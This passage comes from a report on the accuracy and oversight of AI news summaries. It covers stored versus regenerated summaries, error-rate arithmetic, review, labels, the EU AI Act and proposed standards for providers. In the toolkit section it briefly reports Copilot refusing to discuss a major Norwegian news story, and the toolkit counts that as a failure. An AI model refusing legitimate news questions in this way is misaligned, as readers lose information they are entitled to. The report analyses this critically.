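| An identifiable text | Yes | Yes | Only if the reader saves it or the provider logs it |
| Review before release | Yes | Possible, but nobody does it | Not by a person, except on a very small scale |
| The same text for all readers | Yes | Yes, until someone replaces it | No |
| A record | Yes, if the outlet keeps old versions | Yes, if the provider keeps old versions | Only in logs |

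Storing a single summary for all readers satisfies three of the four assumptions and should usually cost less than generating a million new ones. Generating a new summary for each reader conflicts with publication norms, but the model's sampling temperature hardly matters. Once the provider stores a randomly sampled summary, it is as fixed as any headline, and a human editor might also have chosen different words on another day.

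Stored summaries suit browsers and phone alerts better than chatbots. A browser company could keep one summary for each version of an article, and a phone company could keep one for each news alert and stack them instead of blending them into a new text. Chatbot users ask about the same event in many different ways and then ask follow-up questions. A chatbot could reuse a stored summary of each article, but it would still have to compose the rest of the answer.

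Stored summaries can also go out of date, so a provider's system would have to discard a summary automatically as soon as the outlet corrected or otherwise changed the article. Generating a new summary for each reader doesn't guarantee an up-to-date answer either. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrected an error on a test page and kept asking OpenAI's search tool about it. The tool repeated the error for about 25 minutes without contacting the site, probably because it was using a saved copy of the page.

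When every request produces a new summary, logs can supply the identifiable text and the record that publication norms require. They would need to contain the summary, the exact source text, the time and the model version. A provider could then establish what one reader saw, but other readers could still see different wording.

### Rare errors and small tests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.2% of the summaries a model generates are false and a tester reads 100 of them. The chance that the tester sees no false summary is

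0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. The product would probably pass. If a million readers then each receive a newly generated summary, about 2,000 of them will get a false one.

The tester would have to read about 1,500 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Reading 100 without finding any is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model with a 3% error rate would pass that test about one time in 20. With a 3% error rate, 30,000 of the million readers would get a false summary.

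Generating a new text for each reader does not in itself mislead more people on average. If one summary in 500 is wrong and each article has a million readers, an average of 2,000 readers per article will be misled, whether the provider generates a summary for each reader or stores one per article. With stored summaries, about 499 articles in 500 would have a correct summary, and the remaining one would mislead all its readers.

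Errors are easier to find and correct when every reader sees the same summary. If a million people see the same false sentence, some of them will probably notice the error, and a single correction protects everyone who arrives later. If those readers arrive evenly over 24 hours and the provider fixes the summary after one hour, it misleads about 42,000 people instead of a million, and the average number misled per article, across all articles, falls from 2,000 to about 80. When each request produces new text, someone who reports an error may get a correct answer on the next try, and so may the employee who investigates. Phone alerts benefit less from being identical, because most people have seen them before anyone can correct them.

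Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across articles. An overall error rate of 0.2% could mean that one article in 100 is confusing enough to produce a false summary 20% of the time, while the others almost never do. Checking ten summaries of each article would expose many of the confusing ones, whereas checking only one would miss most of them.

Providers can look for rare failures in better ways than reading a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad output, even if that output never appears in the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They studied dangers such as help with chemical weapons, and a misattributed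 quotation may be harder to define in advance. Still, a provider that knows about such methods would struggle to justify presenting 100 error-free summaries as a thorough test.

Newsrooms also have to test the chatbot their readers will use, with web search turned on. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports how often models changed their answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On a test of social bias, turning on search raised the share of inconsistent answers from 15% to 21% in the chat window and from 13% to 19% through the channel for developers. On a safety test without search, the chat window was nearly twice as inconsistent as the developer channel. The effect of search was clearer than the difference between the two channels, which could be partly chance.

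### Whether a person must read every text

On the strictest view, taking care over a text requires that someone has read it. Impress's code comes close to this, and the law firm Wiggin quotes IPSO as saying that "people not technology should make the final decisions". MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* reports that the newspaper's 2023 code called generative AI "not reliable or consistent" and required a senior editor to approve any exceptional use of AI-generated text in published journalism. Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI* reports that the newspaper revised the code in March 2026 but kept senior approval for significant uses.

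After the Mangione alert, Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice", according to Silicon UK. As an objection to random sampling, this is too narrow. Apple could remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and the model would still write a false headline whenever the false word was the most likely one.

The argument from review is stronger, because the duty of care protects each person a text names. If one summary in 500 falsely says that a head teacher is under arrest, the accuracy of the other 499 does not help that teacher.

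The best objection to a fixed text is that any error the reviewers miss reaches every reader, as happened with the Sacramento Bee's AI version. Had the tool written a new version for each reader, many might have received a correct one. But an error in a fixed text is much easier to find and repair, and on a web page that advantage should usually outweigh the wider spread. For a phone alert, whether it does depends almost entirely on how good the review is.

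Requiring a person to read every text would also prohibit nearly all chatbot answers about the news, including accurate ones. People who think chatbots should not answer questions about the news will accept that, but others will want to know whether anything short of human review could count as taking care.

### Whether testing and automatic checks can count as care

Another view is that a publisher can take care over the process that produces the texts. One part of the journalism institute Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) takes this approach. It lets a newsroom publish chatbot answers without prior human review if the tool has clear safeguards and is "trained on verified material", and if the editorial team monitors it regularly.

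Journalism has a precedent in live broadcasting. No editor approves each sentence of a live interview, so the broadcaster takes care by choosing and briefing the presenter, having a producer listen, and correcting mistakes on air. Steigenberger includes "effective oversight" among the things IPSO considers important when publishers use AI, and that phrase could cover a well-run process. But a live broadcast reaches everyone in the same form and leaves a recording, so it lacks only one of the four properties, while a chatbot answer can lack all of them.

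A serious process for a summarizer would include repeated tests of the real product, logs, and an automatic comparison of each summary with its source before the reader sees it. The comparison matters most because it checks the summary each reader is about to get, whereas tests check other summaries and logs can be reviewed only after the reader has seen the text.

It is not yet clear how well automated checks of AI-generated summaries work. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) tested one on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error such as a wrong name or date. Their system split each summary into claims and collected evidence from the article, Wikipedia and the web. Two models then rated how strongly the evidence contradicted each claim, and a third rewrote any claim with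 a high rating.

The system left the 43 true summaries unchanged but raised the average factuality score of the false ones only from 67 to 69 out of 100, so most of the planted errors evidently remained. It took about 60 seconds per summary. It used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat to do the checking, which are well behind current models, and the researchers had set it to intervene cautiously. GPT-5.5's verdicts in the browser study mostly matched human ones, so a check built on a newer model would probably catch far more errors.

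A news summarizer can also reject doubtful summaries much more readily, because it can show the outlet's own headline instead of repairing them. Suppose a check catches 90% of false summaries and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. It would remove 1,800 of the 2,000 false summaries in the earlier example and let 200 through. About 50,000 readers would see an ordinary headline in place of a true summary, which is a small drawback by comparison.

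Slow checks are much more practical if the provider stores one summary per article. A minute of checking is acceptable for one text, even for fairly urgent news. Checking a million separate texts at that speed would take almost two years of computing time, and each reader would have to wait a minute for their summary.

Providers could also use the variation to detect errors. If ten attempts at a summary differ on who was arrested, the provider has good reason to withhold all ten. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* proposes a similar check for retrieval, in which a system would test whether repeated searches find the same sources before it writes, and warn the reader if they do not. These checks would catch errors that vary between attempts, but not a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

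The most serious objection to process-based care is that it could excuse every individual error. Every process sometimes fails, so a provider could answer each complaint by showing that its tests were thorough and the complainant was unlucky. Press codes avoid this problem by requiring newspapers to correct errors even when they took care. A provider that generates a new text for every request often has nothing to correct, and the Munich judges did not accept that changed output settled the matter. Process-based care is a much more convincing standard when the provider can retrieve the disputed text and reach the people who read it.

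The provider also holds most of the evidence about how often its chatbot fails. Outsiders have to sample the chatbot's summaries themselves or trust the company's figures, whereas a newspaper's readers can judge its summaries by reading them.

### Extracts and original headlines

The simplest way to keep a model from attributing its own words to an outlet is to show only the outlet's words. A phone could display the original alert, which an editor has already written for a small screen. A search engine could quote a sentence or two from the article and link to it. Such text has an author and a record, and an editor has normally read it. Apple and Google have both resorted to this approach for some news.

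This would have prevented the Mangione alert completely, and it would leave little doubt about whose words the reader was seeing.

An extract copied word for word from an article can still misrepresent it. Suppose an article says, "Police have arrested the head teacher, according to posts shared widely on Monday. The force said the posts were false." An extract containing only the first sentence would quote the article accurately but badly mislead readers. An editor or algorithm choosing an extract still has to check it against the rest of the article.

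The scores in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) probably reflect the scoring method more than how faithful extracts and generated summaries are to the article. *Consistency Evaluation* compared several language models with TextRank, an older method that picks out existing sentences. All of them scored roughly 80% for consistency with the article, and TextRank did not come first, even though a copied sentence cannot contradict its article unless the article contradicts itself. The reference summaries, written by BBC journalists, scored lowest, and the differences between the methods were smaller than the scoring system's margin of error. A provider that relied on such a score as its automatic check would reject good journalism and learn little about its own product.

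Extracts also can't make up for a bad source. Hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought in December 2025, researchers asked Google who had won. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that the AI overview declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one made that claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. An extract would have repeated the joke, but under the name of the account that made it, so a reader would have had a much better chance of recognizing it.

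The strongest objection to allowing only extracts is that they can't provide much of what people want from these products, such as an explanation in Hindi of an English report, a comparison of three outlets' accounts of a trial, or an answer to a follow-up question that no reporter anticipated. The restriction would take little away from notifications, because the original alert is already short and the reader can open the article, but it would remove most of what a chatbot offers. A rule limited to extracts is therefore easiest to defend where the outlet has already written a suitable short text and an invented one would appear under its name.

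## What labels, warnings and source links do for readers

A provider that writes its own summaries can include a label naming AI as the author, a warning that the text may be wrong, or links to the sources. These are easy to add and leave readers better informed. Whether they also satisfy the duty of accuracy depends largely on what readers do with them.

### A test of labels and memory

One of the most direct tests of an AI label comes from *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), in which Sim, Eiger and Kohno studied whether errors in AI summaries distort people's memory of an event they have watched. They used two short animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The only important difference was the road sign, a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

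The researchers first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post that describes the study in detail, reports that each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes. Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and 60% added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

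Those figures are weak evidence about news summaries. The source was a video, not a news article, and the test was small, with one prompt applied to two clips. The second half of the study is more relevant because it tested how a false summary affects readers.

Participants watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. The researchers had edited the AI text so that some summaries matched the clip and others named the wrong sign. They told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Everyone then took a memory test of 12 two-choice questions. The researchers analysed the results of 328 people.

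Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign. Only 44.8% of those who read a misleading summary did, which is worse than guessing. Participants had not forgotten the whole clip, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or night.

Labeling a summary as AI-written did not affect how readily people accepted a false detail in it, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). The rate was the same whether they believed a machine or a person had written the summary. People who trusted AI less or knew more about it were no less likely to accept the detail.

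The gap of 39 percentage points probably overstates the lasting harm, because it includes any help from the accurate summaries as well as the damage from the misleading ones. Participants also read the summary and took the test in the same session. In experiments published in 1978 with the same pair of road signs, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found that misleading information had a larger effect just before a test than straight after the event. Some participants may have forgotten the sign and relied on the text. The result is much the same for news readers, who come away with the false version either way.

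News readers also differ from these participants in that they have rarely seen the event themselves, so they have no memory of it to check the summary against. An earlier experiment, described by the psychology news site PsyPost, came closer to their situation. Participants read articles, then either read a summary or talked to a chatbot, and both the summaries and the chatbots could be honest or misleading. Misleading chatbots distorted memory the most. Misleading summaries slightly increased the number of false memories, but the increase could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of summaries. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a false summary distorts memory of an article as strongly as it distorted memory of the crash.

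### Influence on sceptical readers

Labels are meant to make readers more careful. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, suggests that many readers are already sceptical and that their scepticism doesn't help them much. Participants ranked the AI summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it above the reviews, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful.

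The researchers conclude that warnings meant to raise scepticism may fail in such cases, because people underestimate how far the summary has already shaped their judgement. They suggest prompting users to reflect on the summary's influence. Choosing between products or places differs from learning the news, but the same problem could well arise. For example, a reader who generally distrusts AI overviews can still remember a claim in one that a company is a fraud.

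Source links may raise readers' confidence in a text that nobody has checked. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed people statements from a chatbot that analyses data and planted errors in four of them. One false statement gave email's share of web traffic among people aged 45 to 70 as 45%, when that was the figure for all ages. The researchers expected citations to expose the errors and lower the false statements' ratings. Overall, participants tended to rate statements as more accurate when they came with citations. These citations led to steps in a calculation, so the finding may not carry over fully to links to newspapers. If it does, a link makes a true summary more persuasive and may do the same for a false one.

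### Whom readers trust and blame

Readers' trust in an AI answer also varies with their trust in the source it cites. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, a comment piece for Press Gazette, reports results from an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, published the survey as its *Artificial Intelligence Publisher Impact Study*. More than 90% of people trusted the AI answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with only about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

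The AOP has an interest in showing that publishers' names are valuable, because publishers want AI companies to pay for their journalism. The survey also found only a correlation in what people reported, and trusting people may rate both the outlet and the answer highly. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it implies that a false answer is most convincing when it cites a reputable outlet. That outlet may not have made the claim, as the sourcing failures in the EBU and BBC audit showed.

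Readers also put some of the blame for errors in AI summaries on news outlets. The BBC published audience research alongside that audit in October 2025. AIB, an association of international broadcasters, reports in *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. People who saw errors blamed news providers as well as AI developers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible, and that many expected publishers and regulators to step in.

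This reaction is unfair to an outlet whose report was accurate, but it is understandable. A reader who sees the BBC's name beside a false sentence usually can't tell whether the BBC wrote it, supplied it or had nothing to do with it. A prominent label naming the provider might help the reader complain to the right company. How much of the blame it would shift is unclear, because neither the BBC's findings nor the AOP's compare labelled summaries with unlabelled ones.

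### How often readers open the sources

A source link helps only the readers who open it, and few do. Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

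These searches covered every subject, and someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has little reason to open a source. People may check more often when a claim surprises them or could cost them money. Reeves notes that the AOP survey also found a low rate of clicks from AI answers to publishers. At Pew's rate, if a million people saw a false overview, about 10,000 would open any of its sources. Some would open a page unrelated to the error, and others would not read far enough to notice it.

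Source links are useful even when few readers click them, because one reader who reports a mistake can protect others. They also let researchers, lawyers and news outlets check where a claim came from. But links give ordinary readers only weak protection. The Munich judges reached a similar view when they refused to accept that linking to the sources excused Google's false overviews.

### What EU law requires since August 2026

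The EU has made some of these labels compulsory. Article 50(4) of its AI Act covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation using the AI, which the Act calls the deployer, must disclose that AI was used. It is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

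The European Commission confirms that Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but the disclosure duty for published text began on schedule.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include the example of a newspaper website that carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless it has gone through human review or editorial control.

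For the exemption to apply, someone with relevant knowledge must review the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spelling checks, quick approvals, written editorial policies and reviews by other AI systems don't count. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. For example, if an editor approves summary bullets in the morning and software regenerates them when the article changes at noon, the newsroom would need to label the new version.

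Letting journalists remove bad summaries, as Bloomberg does, would not be enough for a summary that nobody had examined. The Wall Street Journal's summaries would probably qualify, because an editor checks each one. Without that check, its "What's this?" button might not be enough, because the European Commission wants readers to be able to notice the disclosure without taking any special action, at the latest when they first see the text. A notice in the terms of use or behind several menus does not meet that standard.

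The exemption also makes it easier to find out who is responsible. A publisher relying on it should make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility public and easy to find, so the head teacher in the earlier example would at least know where to send her complaint.

Deployers can also show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate. The code covers both the labelling duty and the evidence of human review. It will probably matter most to organisations outside the media, since the European Commission lets news organisations rely on their existing editorial processes and professional standards.

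The Act is stricter than some newsrooms' press codes. Germany's Presserat sees no need for a duty to label AI text, but the Act now requires German newspapers to label unreviewed AI summaries on matters of public interest. In other respects the Act requires less. A newspaper could publish a false summary with a clear label and still comply with Article 50(4), which covers the text's origin, not its accuracy. The European Commission says that labelling a deepfake does not make it lawful if other laws prohibit it. The same reasoning should apply to a labelled summary that defames someone.

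### Why AI overviews are a borderline case

It is unclear whether Article 50(4) covers AI overviews, because the article applies only to published text. The European Commission treats a text as published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, either at once or one after another. Article 50(4) does not cover a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see.

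An overview has something in common with both the newspaper summary and the chatbot answer. Google could argue that its system writes each overview for one search, so only one person sees it. Measurements partly support this, since two overviews for the same query on different dates were almost never identical. But anyone can type the query, and the person searching may not have asked for generated text. If Google stores an overview and shows it to thousands of people who search for the same thing, it fits the definition of published text fairly well.

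A single summary stored for all readers is closer to the legal definition of publication, so providers have a slightly perverse incentive to generate a new text each time, which gives them a better argument that they have published nothing. Few companies would redesign a product to avoid a label, because labels cost so little, but it is odd for the law to require less of the newly generated summaries, which are harder to correct.

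A phone notification is also visible to only one person, so the chatbot example may exclude it, but Apple labels its summaries anyway. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer on any of these products.

Other parts of Article 50 apply to providers even if this one does not. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text in a machine-readable form, unless the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter its input. These marks help other software recognise AI text, but readers can't see them.

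### Honesty and the burden of checking

The best argument for labels is that readers are entitled to know who wrote what they are reading, even if the label changes nobody's mind. A summary that appears under the BBC's name and hides Apple's part in it deceives readers about its author, even if the facts are right. A label that readers notice removes most or all of that deception.

Labels could also help readers trust a summary about as much as its accuracy deserves, but a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is too vague for this purpose. It is true of a product that makes a mistake in one of every ten summaries and of one that makes a mistake in one of every ten thousand. Readers would learn more from a published error rate, but they still would not know which summaries to doubt.

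Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 1,000 summaries are false. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, a summary with the warning still has a 2% chance of being false. If the provider instead puts the warning only on summaries flagged by an automatic check, and the check flags 90% of the false summaries and 5% of the true ones, the warning would appear on 18 false summaries and 49 true ones. About 27% of the summaries with a warning would then be false, compared with only about 0.2% of the rest. Readers could make good use of that warning, but a provider that knows a particular summary has a 27% chance of being false should reconsider showing it at all.

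Selective labels can mislead readers, who may assume that text without a warning is correct. The EU's exemption could have a similar effect. If only unreviewed summaries carry a label, readers may reasonably infer that a person has properly checked the others. Even a proper check can miss an error, as happened at the Sacramento Bee.

The argument against relying on warnings is that they leave the checking to readers, who are least able to do it. The provider has the source text and the software to compare it with the summary, while readers have only the summary and perhaps a link. If a million readers each spent one minute checking the same stored summary, they would spend more than 16,000 hours on a job that an editor could do once. Most people choose a summary to save time, and they would lose that benefit if they followed a warning to check everything.

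Providers can fairly argue that people accept imperfect tools all the time and that an adult who has read a clear warning can decide whether a quick summary is worth the risk, but that choice does nothing for the people the summary describes. In the crash experiment, participants who knew that AI had written the summary were just as likely as the others to remember the wrong sign. If the false detail had been an arrest, the label would have done little to protect the person named.

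A label can therefore meet the duty to be honest about authorship, and a link can make an error easier to trace. But neither corrects the error, and given the evidence, a provider has little reason to assume that readers will catch it.

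## Standards proposed for companies that summarize news

Even with labels and links, readers have to do most of the checking, and no press council oversees the companies that write most AI summaries. Broadcasters, publishers, two German law professors and the UK's competition authority have therefore drafted duties for these companies. All of them want summaries to name their sources properly, but they say much less about what a company should do after it gets something wrong.

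### The broadcasters' toolkit

The most detailed standard comes from the BBC and the EBU, which based it on the errors they found in their audit of chatbots. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) lists four things that a good answer to a news question needs: accuracy, context, a clear distinction between fact and opinion, and proper sourcing.

Accuracy covers both the facts and the way an answer relays its source. A quotation has to contain the speaker's exact words and name the right speaker. ChatGPT named the wrong speaker when it credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister.

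The list includes context because an answer can mislead even when every number in it is right. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which works out to about 11%. According to its source, only 29 of the events had enough data for a verdict, so the share among those was 86%.

Summaries should label opinions clearly and say whose they are. Copilot, for example, presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Key claims should have a source that contains them and that readers can find, open and check. Gemini once supported a claim about Greenland by linking to another of its own answers. Yezza and colleagues argue that readers must be able to verify an answer because no editor oversees it, though few readers open the sources.

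The toolkit also covers general faults in chatbot behavior. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case whom Norwegian outlets had generally not named. The name may well have been correct, so a fact-check alone would not have caught the problem. Copilot refused to discuss the case of a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest news stories. Yezza and colleagues count such refusals as failures, so a company can't meet the standard by declining every difficult question.

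The toolkit is stricter on accuracy than a press code. The Editors' Code requires newspapers to take care, while the toolkit's checklist includes the standard that "all facts presented by the assistant are accurate", which no newspaper achieves. The toolkit sets no maximum error rate, no procedure for corrections and no penalty. It is presented as a contribution to the conversation, and it works better as a description of good answers than as a draft rule.

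A regulator that wanted to turn it into a rule would have to choose a number and decide what to count. Suppose the rule required 99% of sentences to be free of error. If errors were independent, the share of ten-sentence summaries with no error would be

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so about one summary in ten could contain a mistake. To get 99% of summaries completely right, a company would need about 99.9% of sentences to be right. It could advertise either product as "99% accurate".

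### The publishers' campaign

In May 2025 the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, announced five principles for AI companies at a congress in Kraków. EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) lists the backers, which include associations of broadcasters in North America, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. The principles now form the basis of a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out". In the wording of FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, an appeal from a magazine publishers' association, AI companies must:

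1. use news content only with the permission of whoever produced it;
2. recognise the value of that content;
3. make the original source behind AI-generated content "visible and verifiable";
4. reflect the diversity of the world's news outlets;
5. work openly with media organisations on shared standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

The organisers have made their wording firmer. In May 2025 they used the fifth principle to invite companies to enter a formal dialogue, and now they say companies must engage. They have also added the slogan "No consent – no content" to the first principle.

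The campaign is about distorted news, but it demands surprisingly little on accuracy. The third principle is headed "Accuracy, attribution, provenance", but the sentence under it deals only with showing the source. A company could put a false summary above a correct link and still comply with that sentence. The fifth principle leaves the actual standards for later talks. The campaign also does not demand corrections, although its members publish corrections themselves.

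The organisers can't compel anyone to take part. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, said she hoped AI companies would act if enough organisations endorsed the campaign. The EBU and BBC wrote in their audit that the EBU was talking to large technology companies on its members' behalf. The EBU has also pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism, and has said that independent monitoring of chatbots is essential.

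### A separate category in German law

German media law sorts online services into categories with different duties, and AI search fits none of them well. An AI search provider writes its own text, as a publisher does, but algorithms rather than editors control the wording. Oster and Busch think this uncertainty is itself a reason to legislate. They propose that Germany's federal states, which are responsible for media law, create a new category for AI search, perhaps called "AI service".

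Under the proposal, a provider would be responsible for the text its system generates and for how it presents that text. It would have to take all technically possible and necessary measures to prevent invented content and systematic distortion. It would also have to name and link to its sources, and could not sell this as an extra. The provider would have to be open about how it trains its models and how it selects and ranks sources, and tell users when it tailors answers to them. It could not discriminate against journalism.

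Each provider would have to name a representative in Germany to receive legal documents. This is one of the more routine duties, but it might help complainants most. Oster and Busch intend it mainly to help the media authorities enforce the law, but they also expect it to give online publishers a contact point. The Munich publishers sent Google a formal letter and learned that Google could not process complaints at the address they had used.

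The ban on discrimination would be harder to apply. In IPPR's test, for example, ChatGPT favoured the Guardian over the Daily Mail, which could be due to bias in the system, a licence, or a newspaper's decision to block OpenAI's software. An authority would need the provider's data to identify the cause before it could call the gap unfair.

The states cannot add their own requirements where the EU's Digital Services Act already harmonises the rules, but they can legislate to protect the diversity of media and opinion. Oster and Busch therefore advise the states to justify each duty on that ground. It easily supports a duty to link to newspapers but is a weaker basis for a duty to correct a false claim about one person, and their list includes no procedure for such corrections. The Act itself is unlikely to be amended before the European Commission's evaluation in 2027.

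### What the UK requires of Google

Of these standards, only the CMA's rules for Google have legal force. The CMA imposed them on 3 June 2026 under the UK's new regime for digital markets, and called the opt-out a "world first". The rules apply only to Google, because the CMA had designated it in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in general search, so they don't cover summaries from ChatGPT or Perplexity.

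The rules let publishers withhold their pages from training and from "grounding", the use of web pages to write or check an answer. Google may not punish them by ranking their pages lower in ordinary search results. The rules cover answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, and also forbid retaliation outside the UK.

Most of the duties, including attribution, took effect on 3 December 2026, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google has three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages, which explains the nine-month period mentioned in some press reports. As of 5 December, there seems to be no public assessment of whether Google met the 3 December deadline.

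Google began testing an opt-out switch with some UK site owners in June. EMARKETER's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty* reports that Google warned them that anyone who opted out would get no visitors from its AI features. Google also said it would later offer the switch worldwide. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* notes that the reports Google launched with the switch did not appear to include the click figures that the CMA requires.

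#### Attribution without an accuracy target

The CMA first proposed that Google should attribute content "sufficiently". Many respondents to the consultation, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, wanted clearer direction, such as a minimum standard or "prominent" attribution. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. In the final version, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it, while taking account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". This is clearer than "sufficiently", but a company could still use aesthetics to justify a wide range of choices about attribution.

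The CMA originally proposed that Google measure how factual its answers are and publish the figures. Google replied that the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals and be of no use to publishers. The CMA dropped the proposal, partly because generated answers are "inherently probabilistic and cannot be always completely accurate". It also feared that if only Google published figures, nobody could compare them with its rivals' results, and it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than its rivals. Google now has to explain only the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality.

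The first reason is weak, because error rates are useful only for products that make errors. The concern about fairness between companies is more reasonable, but it is a reason to measure them all. An outside body could ask every product the same questions, as the EBU and BBC did, without any company revealing how its system works.

#### No right to a correction

The British press regulator Impress and the Guardian's owner were among those who asked for a complaints process through which publishers could request corrections when Google misattributed their content. The CMA judged this more onerous than necessary, because Google might have to handle complaints about a significant share of several billion websites. It pointed to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and to publishers' right to withdraw affected pages. Google must still explain how publishers can flag wrong or missing attribution,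 but the rules do not entitle publishers to a reply.

The number is large because the CMA's definition of a publisher includes anyone who puts content on the web. A process limited to false statements about named people, or to words wrongly attributed to a news outlet, would be much smaller but still costly.

Withdrawing a page is also a poor substitute for a correction. Until the control for individual pages is available, an outlet may have to withhold a whole section of its site because of one article. Withholding pages also can't stop a system from crediting the outlet with claims taken from elsewhere, as Gemini did in the audit. Google argued that withdrawing pages would not solve systemic factual problems, because its answers vary.

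Opting out might even make summaries less accurate. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that Google has plenty of substitutes for the sites that leave, including Reddit, Wikipedia and sites that rephrase newspapers' work. If a local newspaper withdraws its careful report on a head teacher whom police interviewed as a witness, the overview may rely on a forum where people say she was arrested. Opting out would then protect the newspaper's name but leave the head teacher worse off. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that publishers also doubt how much the control protects them.

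Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, then annually as long as the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version of these reports. Several publishers' groups wanted an independent audit at the outset. The CMA did not order one, but it can commission an expert report or open an investigation if it has concerns.

### Other regulators and the companies' own promises

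On 17 June the CMA imposed two more requirements on Google, covering fair ranking and data portability, according to *The tiger awakes*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe. The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law, and the CMA says it will take account of how that investigation develops. Ofcom's November 2025 paper on "answer engines" dealt with search and online safety. The EU's labelling duties apply to some summaries but do not require them to be true. As of early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the Commission seems to have proposed an accuracy standard for news summaries.

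Companies have also made their own promises. In a February 2025 statement to the BBC, quoted by DW, OpenAI said it supports publishers by helping ChatGPT's users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". This describes the product and gives readers little to hold OpenAI to. Apple's labels and warnings and Google's limits on overviews for breaking news are more useful, but either company can withdraw them at any time.

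Licensing deals could go further. The Keyword mentions a paid programme for publishers whose work Microsoft uses in Copilot's answers, as well as deals that OpenAI has signed. An outlet whose work a company wants to license could ask the company to show the outlet's name only beside verbatim extracts, remove a false summary within an hour and keep logs. Unless the parties publish their contracts, outsiders can't tell whether any contain such terms. Normally only the parties could enforce a private contract, so a person falsely accused in a summary could not rely on it. Outlets without a deal would not benefit from its terms.

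### The proposals compared

| | Broadcasters' toolkit | "Facts In: Facts Out" | Proposed German category | UK rules for Google | Companies' public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Does not assign it | Calls on AI companies to act | Provider, for the text it generates | Google, for attribution and transparency | Apple names itself as author of its summaries |
| Accuracy target | All facts and quotations correct | None yet; standards to follow from talks | All possible and necessary measures against invention and distortion | None; Google explains how it measures factuality | Apple warns that meaning may change |
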